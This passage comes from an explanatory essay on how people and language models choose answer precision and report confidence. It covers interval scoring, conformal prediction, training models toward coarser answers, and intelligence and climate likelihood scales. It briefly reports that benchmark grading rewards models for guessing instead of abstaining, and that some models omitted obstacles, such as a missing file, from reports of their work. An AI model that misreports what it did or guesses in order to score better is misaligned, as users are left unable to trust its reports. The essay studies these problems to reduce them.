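where q is a number up to 1 that expresses how much the inquirer cares about information. Leaving one more possibility open adds its probability to P(A) and costs q/n. The inquirer should therefore rule out every possibility with a probability below q/n and leave the others open.

John's acquaintance assigns a probability of 0.1 to his having no children or one, 0.4 to two, 0.3 to three and 0.2 to four or more. With q = 1, she rules out every option with a probability below 1/4 and answers "two or three". With q = 0.5, the threshold falls to 1/8 and she answers "at least two". With q = 0.2, the threshold is 1/20 and she rules out nothing.

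The rule also avoids the lottery paradox. Each of the 1,000 tickets wins with a probability of 0.001, which is never below q/1,000, so the inquirer doesn't conclude that any particular ticket will lose.

Like the principle of indifference, the rule depends on how the inquirer divides the possibilities. If the acquaintance had listed "three or more" as one possibility, with a probability of 0.5, there would have been three possibilities and a threshold of 1/3 at q = 1. She would then have answered "at least two" instead of "two or three". Levi can reply that the question determines the list, which is reasonable when somebody has asked a definite question. His rule also gives no credit for a near miss, so the answer "three" is worth the same whether John has two children or nine.

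### Scoring an interval

The Brier score is proper, meaning that it rewards a forecaster for reporting her real probability of an event. For an estimate of a number, statisticians often use another proper rule, the *interval score*, which adds the width of the interval to a penalty for missing. If a forecaster gives an interval from l to u that should contain the truth with probability 1 − α, her score is

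(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance from the true value to the interval),

where the distance is 0 if the interval contains the true value. Lower scores are better.

To see why the rule is proper, suppose the forecaster raises u by one unit. This always adds one unit to her penalty for width, and it cuts her penalty for missing by 2/α units if the truth lies above the new end. Her expected penalty falls as long as the probability that the truth lies that high exceeds α/2. The same holds at the lower end, so her best interval leaves a probability of α/2 on each side and contains the truth with probability 1 − α.

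The table shows the scores of four 90% intervals for the size of the audience, which was actually 52. With α = 0.1, the penalty is 20 points for each person by which an interval misses.

| Interval | Contains 52 | Width | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 56 | yes | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 53 to 55 | no | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| 30 to 80 | yes | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 58 to 60 | no | 2 | 120 | 122 |

The narrow near miss, "53 to 55", ranks above the correct but very wide "30 to 80". This ranking makes sense for someone setting out chairs, whose losses grow with the size of the error, but not for someone opening a combination lock, where being off by one is as bad as being off by a thousand. Anyone who scores estimates this way, or judges truthlikeness, should first check that near misses are useful for the purpose.

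### How people choose

In 1995, Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster studied how people trade accuracy against informativeness. They showed people competing interval estimates of a quantity, along with its true value, and asked which estimate was better. For the number of United Nations member countries in 1987, which was 159, one estimate was 140 to 150 and the other was 50 to 300. About 90% of respondents preferred the first, although only the second contained the true value.

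The interval score partly supports them. For 90% intervals, the narrow estimate scores 10 + 20 × 9 = 190 and the wide one scores 250, so the narrow one does better. For 95% intervals, each unit of error adds 40, so the narrow estimate scores 370 and the wide one, still at 250, does better. Yaniv and Foster described such preferences with a formula that divides the distance between the truth and the interval's midpoint by the interval's width, then adds the natural logarithm of the width, multiplied by a weight for informativeness. With a weight of 1, the narrow estimate gets 3.7 and the wide one 5.6, where lower is again better.

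Preferences like these give advisers a reason to offer intervals that are too narrow for the confidence they claim, because an adviser who says "50 to 300" will be right but look useless.

Morris Goldsmith, Asher Koriat and Amit Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) studied how speakers decide how precise to be. Their participants answered general-knowledge questions about quantities twice, once with a narrow interval and once with a wide one, and then chose which answer to report. Their choices were consistent with reporting the narrow interval if their confidence in it passed some threshold, and the wide one otherwise. In 2005, Goldsmith, Koriat and Ainat Pansky tested people's memory of a text immediately, after a day and after a week. As people forgot details, they gave less precise answers, which offset part of the loss in accuracy.

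This threshold rule is easier to apply than Levi's, but it doesn't account for the value of extra detail. It can also require a ridiculously coarse answer. Rakefet Ackerman and Goldsmith found in 2008 that people in that position often gave a more informative answer that they were not confident about, apparently because they wanted to say something useful even if that meant breaking their own standard for accuracy.

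### Conformal prediction

A threshold on confidence works only if the confidence reflects how likely an answer is to be correct. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, turns even badly calibrated confidence into sets of answers with a known error rate.

Suppose a program gives each photograph of an aircraft a separate probability of showing an airplane, a glider and a helicopter, and the user wants sets of types that contain the right one 90% of the time. The user needs some photographs, say 99, that have known answers and were not used in training.

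1. For each of the 99, subtract the program's probability for the right answer from 1. The result is high when the program was badly wrong.
2. Put the 99 results in order and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new photograph, report every type for which the same calculation gives 0.85 or less, which means every type with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the program gives 0.5 to a glider, 0.4 to an airplane and 0.1 to a helicopter, its answer is the set "glider or airplane". If it gives 0.97 to a glider, its answer is just "glider". The answer becomes less precise when the program's confidence is lower.

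If the new photograph is of the same kind as the other 99, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order (ignoring ties). It therefore has a 0.9 probability of falling among the first 90, and whenever it does, the set contains the right type. This guarantee holds even if the program's probabilities are inaccurate, although the sets will then be larger.

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) states the assumption that cases are drawn independently from a single distribution. This assumption fails if the user calibrates on photographs taken in summer and applies the threshold to photographs taken in winter fog. The guarantee is also an average over cases. A program that is right on 99% of the easy photographs and 54% of the hard ones still reaches 90% overall if a fifth of the photographs are hard. Finally, the guarantee concerns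 only errors. A program that reported all three types nine times in ten, and no type the tenth time, would satisfy it without using the photographs.

### Making a model's answers coarser

Free text has no fixed list of answers to include or leave out, so Jiang and colleagues draw 100 answers to each question from a model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They group answers that mean the same thing, start with the most frequent one, and add the others in order of similarity to it. If the most frequent date for Brexit is 2020, they add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 is more common than 2019, because a phrase that covers neighbouring years is easier to write. GPT-4o then writes one vaguer claim to cover each of the growing sets.

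A calibration set determines how much of the sample a claim must cover. Jiang and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a collection of 4,326 short factual questions that are hard for models. They used half the questions to choose the coverage for each permitted error rate and the other half to test it. Accuracy on the second half stayed within the guaranteed range and close to its lower limit, so the claims were hardly vaguer than necessary. But they permitted error rates of 55% to 95%, so most answers could be wrong even when the guarantee held.

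Asking the model to be less specific worked worse, because it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something". Jiang and colleagues therefore trained a model on their rewritten claims. At a moderate confidence level, the trained model changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to "born in the year 1994". At a higher level, it wrote that he was born on a day that is not a common birthdate, which gives almost no information and does not follow from the original date.

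*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) applies the idea to long answers, where one doubtful detail can spoil a good paragraph. In 2023, Google's chatbot Bard claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the very first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The claim would have been true without "the very first". The paper's method, *selective abstraction*, splits a response into single claims and asks the model for its confidence in each. If its confidence in a claim is below a set threshold, the model writes a series of vaguer versions, and the program keeps the most specific one that reaches the threshold. Goldsmith and Koriat found that people follow the same rule.

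To measure how much information survives, Goren and colleagues count how many entities a claim could describe. Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. The information in "born in London" is

1 − log(20,313) / log(12,352,844) ≈ 0.39,

and "born in England" gets 0.28. Goren and colleagues then compared their method with deleting doubtful claims, using the error rate averaged over different amounts of retained information. Across five models, selective abstraction lowered this figure by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on questions from many fields. The largest reduction was 36%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies. The advantage was smaller, 7% and 8%, over a method that let the model revise each doubtful claim in one step, so much of the benefit comes from rewriting claims instead of deleting them.

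Jiang and colleagues infer uncertainty from disagreement among 100 samples, while Goren and colleagues use the confidence stated in the model's output, which takes much less compute. Both methods can use a calibration set to choose the threshold.

### Teaching a model to choose the level itself

Both methods edit an answer after the model has produced it. Ellinger and Groh (2026) instead trained models to give an answer at the right level of precision directly, in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*. Before training a model, they asked it when and where 1,640 well-known people were born and died, and drew 20 answers to each question. The training target was the most precise value that at least 16 of the 20 answers supported. If the answers disagreed about the day of Einstein's birth but 16 of them implied 1879, the target was "1879". If at least 16 answers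 were usable but shared no value at any level of precision, the target was "I don't know".

The targets thus depend on what the model repeats, true or not. Ellinger and Groh added a little training on other topics, using the most precise correct answer that the model could distinguish from 20 wrong ones.

To score the results, they needed to know what a year is worth compared with a day. They measure the value of a level by how far it narrows the possibilities:

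G(level) = log(initial range / range left at that level) / log(initial range / finest range).

For dates, the initial range is 1,000 years and the finest level of precision is one day. An answer precise to the year therefore has a value of log(1,000) / log(365,000), or 0.54. A correct answer scores the value of its level, a wrong answer scores −1 at any level, and abstaining scores 0.

| Date | Value if right | Place | Value if right |
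|---|---|---|---|
| day | 1.00 | city | 1.00 |
| month | 0.73 | region | 0.80 |
| year | 0.54 | country | 0.51 |
| decade | 0.36 | continent | 0.18 |
| century | 0.18 | | |

Suppose a model has a probability of 0.6 of getting a full date right and 0.95 of getting the year right. Its expected scores are

full date: 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 = 0.20,
year: 0.95 × 0.539 − 0.05 ≈ 0.46,
abstaining: 0.

The model should give the year, and switch to the full date only if its probability of getting the date right rises above 0.73. The formula also implies that a vaguer answer must be more likely to be right to be better than no answer, because the reward shrinks while the penalty for an error stays the same. The threshold is 0.5 for a full date, 0.65 for a year and 0.85 for a century.

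Ellinger and Groh tested four models on people they had kept out of the training. They compared training with a simple alternative, capping every answer at one fixed level of precision, such as the year. They chose the cap afterwards, picking the one that scored best on the test questions, which makes it hard to beat. The table shows average scores.

| Model | Dates: untrained | Dates: capped | Dates: trained | Places: untrained | Places: capped | Places: trained |
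|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.34 | −0.08 | 0.10 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −0.24 | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.12 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.38 | −0.19 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The cap alone shows how often models add details that they get wrong. Reducing Ministral's dates to the year raised its accuracy from 38% to 75%, so more than half of its wrong full dates had the right year.

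Training improved the three smaller models on both kinds of question and matched or beat the cap. But it raised the score of Gemma, the largest model, on dates by much less than the cap did, and Gemma's score on places fell slightly, though the drop could be chance. Simply instructing Gemma to give a broader answer when in doubt worked better on places, raising its score to 0.33.

One possible reason is that every model had the same requirement of 16 matching answers. On Gemma's development questions about dates, the targets themselves would have averaged 0.26 with that requirement and 0.36 if all 20 answers had to agree. The stricter rule would have lost few questions. Ellinger and Groh did not retrain Gemma to test whether it would have helped.

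The gains also depend on the penalty for errors. Training lowered Ministral's accuracy on places from 44% to 32% but raised its score, because the model made fewer errors. If errors scored 0, like abstentions, training would have lowered all four models' scores on places. On new kinds of question, such as who wrote a given book, all four gave more correct answers after training. But Gemma also replaced many abstentions with wrong answers, which is worse for anyone who prefers no answer to a wrong one.

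### When all the samples share an error

When asked when the chemist Harold Urey was born, Gemma implied 1898 in all 20 answers, but he was born in 1893. Training removed the day and month from its answer but left the false year. Only an answer as imprecise as "the 1890s" would have been right, and nothing in the sampled answers indicated that the model should be that imprecise. In another 20 answers, Gemma said the Kenyan leader Jomo Kenyatta died in Nairobi, but he died in Mombasa.

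Twenty samples from one model share a source, like the three news reports about Chernobyl that all came from one interview. If the model has learned a false date, the samples will agree on it. So disagreement among samples is good evidence that the model is unsure, but agreement is weaker evidence that it is right. The share of samples that agree can't be treated as the probability of being correct until someone has checked it against known answers, as conformal methods do.

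### Grading that rewards guessing

Models may give too much detail partly because developers' grading encourages it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a student should always guess. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different dates, all wrong.

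Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 right and 36 wrong. The second scores higher, 64 to 60, on a leaderboard that counts correct answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, and just one could give any credit for "I don't know". They argue that a separate hallucination test cannot do much while most of the scores that developers compete on reward guessing.

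They propose stating a confidence target t in each question, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, one point for a right one and zero for abstaining. An agent whose answer is right with probability c then expects

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if c is above t. A target of 0.75 makes an error cost 3 points. The guesser in the example would score 64 − 3 × 36 = −44, and the cautious model would keep its 60.

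Telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer matters because how much it should guess depends on the stakes. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) instead tests systems that search for documents without telling them the penalty, which is 4, so answering is worthwhile only at a confidence of 80% or more. This measures how cautious a product is by default, which is what its users will experience, but not whether it would adapt if a user explained how serious an error would be.

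*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple way to reduce errors on four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in every model but also reduced the number of correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. The paper also compares two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. Under ordinary grading, o4-mini scored slightly higher on SimpleQA. But it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by abstaining. When the questions stated how they would be scored, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate model, since it could tell when the scoring favored guessing.

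### Whether better grading is enough

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the proposal, arguing that a language model cannot detect when it lacks a basis for an answer, so rewarding abstention would only teach it to imitate people by abstaining in the situations where they do. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects more mildly that the 2025 analysis names both ignorance and incentives as causes of hallucination but does not separate them by experiment.

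The strong form of the objection does not fit the results in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026). They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with penalties like those that Kalai and colleagues propose. As the stated target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%. Abstaining at random would not have produced this improvement. But 81% is still well short of the highest target, 90%.

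An earlier attempt at such training had failed, and He and colleagues found a technical reason. The usual training method compares several responses to the same question and divides their rewards by how widely those rewards vary. Suppose half the responses are right and half are wrong. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, which are one unit above and below their average. If the penalty is 9, the rewards are 1 and −9, which are five units above and below their average, and dividing those differences by five gives 1 and −1 again. The model therefore received the same signal whatever the penalty. He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the largest penalties as training went on.

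Models can only roughly separate their right answers from their wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, point out that calibration does not solve this. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help it decide which answers to withhold. In the studies they review, a model's confidence usually ranks a right answer above a wrong one 70% to 85% of the time. They simulated a well-calibrated model near the bottom of that range, with an error rate of 25%. To reduce its error rate to 5% by abstaining, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. A model at 85% would still have to withhold about 28% of them.

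Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, calls benchmark reform "necessary, not sufficient", which fits this evidence. Penalties give developers a reason to use whatever a model can detect about its own reliability, but they do not make the model better at detecting it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise found that accuracy and avoiding hallucination are separate abilities, and that models with about four billion parameters can be as well calibrated as the leading ones.

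A model that is unsure of a full date can still give a useful answer by stating only the year. Yona and colleagues would instead keep the detail and add a word such as "probably". A grader that recognizes only "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" can't score either response fairly. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call their own three categories "a false trichotomy". Accepting only a full date encourages the model to invent the day. If any true answer gets full marks, the model can answer every question about a modern birthday with "in the last thousand years". Ellinger and Groh's formula avoids both problems for dates and places, where the levels of detail are clear. For a question such as who wrote a book, someone first has to decide how much credit "a French author" should get.

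## How to report confidence

After deciding how much detail to give, an agent still has to tell readers how far to trust the answer. A word such as "probably" does this badly, because it can mean that good evidence slightly favours a claim or that poor evidence strongly favours it. Climate scientists, intelligence agencies and armed forces have adopted schemes that separately rate things such as the quality of the evidence and how strongly it favours a claim.

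### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, wrote its guidance on uncertainty in 2010 and still used it for the Sixth Assessment Report, completed in 2023. The guidance defines *likelihood* as the probability of an outcome. It defines *confidence* as how well founded a finding is, based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high.

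American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, issued it in 2015. Later amendments dealt with training and an ombuds office. The table compares the main likelihood terms in the two schemes.

| IPCC term | Probability | ICD 203 term | Probability |
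|---|---|---|---|
| virtually certain | 99–100% | almost certain | 95–99% |
| very likely | 90–100% | very likely | 80–95% |
| likely | 66–100% | likely | 55–80% |
| about as likely as not | 33–66% | roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| unlikely | 0–33% | unlikely | 20–45% |
| very unlikely | 0–10% | very unlikely | 5–20% |
| exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | almost no chance | 1–5% |

The same word can therefore mean different things. An event with a probability of 60% is "likely" under ICD 203 but "about as likely as not" for the IPCC. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so its "likely" covers everything from 66% to 100%, while "likely" in ICD 203 stops at 80%.

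The IPCC's confidence scale is less exact. Its guidance lets authors assign different confidence levels to the same combination of evidence and agreement. Agreement is also weaker evidence when studies share a data set or model, just as three news reports based on one interview are little better evidence than one report. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* adds that the scheme is hard to apply to research on climate policies.

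ICD 203 has a more basic problem, which is that it never defines its confidence levels. It says only that confidence may depend on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of sources, and on the analysts' understanding of the topic. To prevent confusion, it forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

The National Intelligence University (2024), which educates the agencies' staff, criticized these levels in a 2019 paper that became public five years later. Most agencies use "high", "moderate" and "low", but they disagree about the criteria. All of them give most weight to the quality of the sources, and some also consider the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Analysts seem to choose "moderate" by default. The university also objects that the factors that determine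 confidence matter just as much for estimating the probability. It lists four options: better guidance, a more rigorous version of the levels, a replacement, or no change.

To illustrate the overlap, the paper calls it plausible to say that the imaginary country of Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, with moderate confidence, but nonsensical to say that Sylvania almost certainly will, with low confidence. This is right if confidence means the weight of evidence behind the probability, because an extreme probability usually needs more evidence than a middling one. In Walley's model with k = 1, ten trials with five successes are enough to keep the whole range between 45% and 55%, but keeping it at 95% or above takes at least 19 trials, even if all are successes.

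If confidence means the quality of the sources, an analyst can reasonably have low confidence in a judgment and still call it almost certain. An analyst with one poor source on Sylvania can still write that it will almost certainly not invade tomorrow, because countries rarely invade each other on any given day. Analysts therefore need to say what they mean by confidence.

### Grading the source and the content

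NATO grades each incoming report with a letter for its source and a number for its content. Defence organizations have used this system, also called the Admiralty Code, since the 1940s (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025). In a draft of *AJP-2.1*, NATO's doctrine on intelligence procedures, a source gets A if it is completely reliable, B if it usually is, C if it is fairly reliable, D if it usually is not, and E if it is unreliable. Content gets 1 if it is completely credible, 2 if it is probably true, 3 if it is possibly true, 4 if it is doubtful, and 5 if it is improbable. F and 6 mean that the evaluator cannot tell.

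The draft was for Version 1 of Edition B. A catalogue from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence lists Version 3 of that edition, dated May 2022, as the standard in force in August 2026.

A probably true reading from a usually reliable sensor gets B2. F and 6 are useful because they separate the evaluator's ignorance from a bad grade. An evaluator who knows nothing about a source gives it F, while one who knows it is often wrong gives it D or E. But E does not show whether the source knows nothing or says the opposite of what it knows. An agent should discard the report in the first case and reverse it in the second.

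NATO tells evaluators to judge reliability and credibility independently, but they find this difficult. Baker and colleagues found in 1968 that officers' two ratings were strongly correlated, and Samet found in 1975 that officers gave more weight to credibility than to reliability. Some correlation is legitimate, because reliable sources are more often right. But if evaluators just match the letter to the number, the second rating adds no information. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel objected in 2019 that the criteria are imprecise, since evaluators can't tell from "usually reliable" how often a source has to be right.

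The code doesn't record how certain the source claims to be. Lesot, Delavallade and colleagues add this as a separate factor in *Proposition of a semi-automatic possibilistic information scoring process*. Their example is whether a group called the Caucasus Emirate was responsible for the March 2010 bombing of the Moscow metro. They score the certainty expressed by each speaker's wording and the speaker's reliability, then combine the two scores by discounting, which here amounts to multiplying them.

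| Speaker | Claim | Expressed certainty | Reliability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| head of the security agency | the group "could be" responsible | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| the group's leader | it is not responsible | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Home Secretary | it is responsible | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The leader's denial is absolute, but it has a certainty of only 0.30 because he is an unreliable source on this question. A report should keep the original numbers as well as the result. A result of 0.15 could come from a cautious statement by a fairly reliable speaker or a confident one by a very unreliable speaker. Only the first speaker is worth asking for more detail.

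### How readers understand probability words

In 1951, American intelligence officers reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who helped write the estimate, had meant a chance of about 65 percent. He later asked his colleagues what they had meant when they agreed to the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

Publishing a scale does not solve this problem if readers do not use it. In an experiment that David Budescu and colleagues reported in 2014, people in 24 countries read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probabilities the authors meant. Their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. When each term had its numerical range beside it, the estimates came closer to the official ranges and readers distinguished the terms better.

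Numerical ranges help readers most when they appear right beside the words they define. In 2019, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the ICD 203 terms on 924 people. On average, 32% of interpretations agreed with the standard when readers saw only the words, and 66% did when the range followed each term in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Putting the ranges in a separate window or in a box that appeared under the cursor did not help much. Even in the best format, about a third of interpretations fell outside the standard, so a writer who has a particular probability in mind should give the number.

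Readers also let the stated confidence level affect how they interpret a likelihood term. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine De Bruin and colleagues surveyed experts who had written for the IPCC. These experts gave wider probability ranges for a likelihood term when it came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence", although the official scale gives the same range in both cases. Their reading has some basis, since weaker evidence often justifies a wider range.

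People can tell the scales apart if the questions are clear enough. In 2018, Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser divided confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much new information might change the estimate. Each part separately affected how national security professionals judged risky decisions, and in a second experiment inexperienced forecasters consistently distinguished the three parts. This supports replacing "moderate confidence" with a plain statement, such as "this estimate relies on one source, and tomorrow's satellite pictures could change it a lot".

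### What "probably 10 March 1879" leaves open

Language models usually express doubt in ordinary words. Ellinger and Groh point out that if a model gives Einstein's birth date as "probably March 10, 1879", readers can't tell whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt.

| Claim | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| born in 1879 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| born in March 1879 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| born on 10 March 1879 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

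"Probably" fits both models' full dates equally well, but a reader who only needs the year can rely on the first model and not on the second. The first model could give only the month and year, "March 1879", which is correct, since Einstein was born on 14 March. Or it could mark only the day as uncertain, as in "in March 1879, possibly on the 10th". Almost all of the second model's uncertainty is about the year, so it should say "possibly 1879". Adding the month and day would make the answer look better founded than it is.

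### Whether stated confidence can be trusted

A model's stated confidence may fail to match its accuracy. A separate fault is failing to match the model's internal uncertainty, which researchers estimate from the probabilities it gives to words or from how much its answers vary when they repeat a question. For example, all 20 of Gemma's answers about Harold Urey's birth implied the same wrong year, 1898. If the model had added "I am certain", it would have described its internal state correctly but misled the reader. "Probably 1898" would have misled the reader less, but it would have expressed a doubt that the sampled answers didn't show.

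Several measurements show that language models' stated confidence matches their accuracy poorly. In early 2025, Long Phan and colleagues released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The leading models at the time answered few of them correctly but usually stated high confidence, with calibration errors above 70%. These results make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because the researchers kept only questions that earlier models got wrong.

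Smaller models are overconfident on ordinary questions too. Pandey and colleagues asked Apple's on-device model general knowledge questions and had it state its confidence from 0 to 100. Its average confidence was 98.8, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 70 points, which implies that about 29% of the answers were right. The gap was 65 points for Gemma-3-4B, 57 for Ministral-3B and 54 for Llama-3.2-3B.

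Lowering every stated confidence by 70 points would have corrected the Apple model's average without making its confidence useful. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher stated confidence only 47% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. The style of the answers was also a poor guide. Pandey and colleagues compared 858 correct and 2,161 wrong answers, all given with high confidence, on 15 features visible to users, such as length, hedging and readability. A program trained on these features ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 55% of the time.

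Agreement among five answers to the same question was a better guide to the model's reliability than its stated confidence. It ranked right answers above wrong ones 75% of the time on general knowledge questions and 79% of the time on arithmetic problems.

In 2025, Gabrielle Liu and colleagues tested many language models to see whether their hedging matched their internal uncertainty. The hedging mostly failed to reflect how much the models' answers varied. Ordinary prompts improved the match only a little, and methods designed to align confidence with accuracy sometimes made it worse. Prompts based on how people monitor their own thinking improved it by up to 61%.

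Training can change both kinds of match. Mehul Damani and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers makes calibration worse. They added a Brier penalty, so that a model that answers with stated confidence q receives

1 − (1 − q)² if it is right, and
−q² if it is wrong.

Under the new reward, if a model's answer is right with probability p, its expected reward is highest when its stated confidence q equals p, and is then p². The model therefore gains by stating its real chance of being right, and also by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With a reward for correctness alone, the expected reward is p whatever confidence the model states. In experiments, the new reward greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of questions not included in training.

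Ellinger and Groh's training on coarser answers also had an effect beyond dates and places. On three other sets of questions, all four of their models gave coarser answers more often when the untrained model had assigned low probability to its own words, so after training an answer's level of detail partly indicated confidence.

A confidence figure helps little if the report omits what went wrong. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI disclosed that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, and extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Suppose a user asks for a summary of 12 monthly sales files and one is missing. "Sales averaged 400 a month"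 may be correct for the 11 files the model found, but the user will assume it covers the whole year. Adding "probably" would not tell the user that a month is missing.

### The system's data and its attitude

"I am 85% sure" could describe uncertainty in the evidence or in the speaker. Rosa (2026), in *Can machines be uncertain?*, calls the first epistemic uncertainty and the second subjective uncertainty. A person may be completely sure that there are intelligent aliens even though her evidence leaves the question open. Similarly, a network's training data may be uncertain because the people who labeled product reviews disagreed about whether "thanks a lot" was sincere or sarcastic, yet the network may classify every such review as sincere with no uncertainty.

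The question is harder for systems with several parts. In another of Rosa's examples, a neural network gives a claim a probability of 0.85, and the program around it treats any claim above 0.8 as true and draws further conclusions from it. Rosa prefers to say that the system as a whole is not uncertain, because the 0.85 does not have the usual effects of uncertainty, such as making the system hesitate. If one said instead that the system is uncertain but ignores its uncertainty, one would have to explain why a system inherits the uncertainty of some parts and not others, for example when it has two networks and always follows the more certain one.

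On Rosa's view, such a system has no uncertainty to ignore, but a critic can still say that it disregards its evidence, which is a more serious complaint. Rosa's test is also practical. If a program reports 60% confidence that a file is out of date and then deletes it without checking, its report may describe the evidence correctly but not how the program acts. A user needs to know both, so the program should report that the evidence supports 60% confidence and that it treats anything above 50% as settled.

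Some uncertainty can't be expressed as a number. Rosa imagines a pupil, Maria, who knows that there are eight planets but has never heard their names. If someone asks her which is the largest, she can't assign a level of confidence to "Jupiter" or any other answer, because she doesn't know the candidates. An agent in her position should report the question as open and ask for a list of possible answers.

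### Four reports on one delivery

Suppose a clinic has 20 vaccine doses and 50 vaccination appointments on Monday. A delivery is due on Sunday, and nine in ten past deliveries contained at least 30 doses. The manager asks the agent whether there will be enough. The right report depends on what the agent knows about this delivery's size.

| Size of the delivery | Report |
|---|---|
| missing: the delivery note gives no number | "There will be enough if at least 30 doses arrive. The delivery note doesn't give the number. Nine in ten past deliveries were large enough. The supplier can confirm." |
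| imprecise but trusted: the supplier's records show 35 to 45 doses | "Yes. There will be 55 to 65 doses for 50 appointments." |
| from a doubtful source: the driver says 40 but may be guessing | "There is about a 97% chance that there will be enough. This relies on the size of past deliveries and on the driver's figure of 40, which he may not have checked." |
| found false: the clinic had relied on 40, but 14 doses arrived | "Correction: 14 doses arrived, not 40. There are 34 doses for 50 appointments, so the clinic is 16 short." |

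The first report gives the condition that would settle the question and shows that its only probability comes from other deliveries. The second doesn't need "probably" because every number in the supplier's range gives the same answer. If the supplier had said 25 to 35, the total would be 45 to 55 and the question would still be open.

The 97% in the third report assumes that there is a 0.7 probability that the driver checked and that his guesses follow the pattern of past deliveries. His report then doesn't change the probability that he checked, so the chance of having enough is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97. An agent that reported only the 0.7 would seem to be saying that the driver's call had made a shortage more likely, since the chance of having enough was 0.9 before he called. Under ICD 203, 97% counts as "almost certain", even though the only source on this delivery is doubtful. A NATO evaluator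 might grade the driver's report C2.

In the fourth case, it would be misleading to say that confidence in the earlier answer has fallen, because the count has replaced the premise that answer relied on. The agent also has to find what else depended on the figure of 40. If the clinic had offered its ten expected spare doses to extra patients, the correction should include withdrawing those offers. If the agent had learned only that the driver was guessing, without a new count, it should have gone back to the first report, because an unsupported guess of 40 is no evidence that there will be too few doses.
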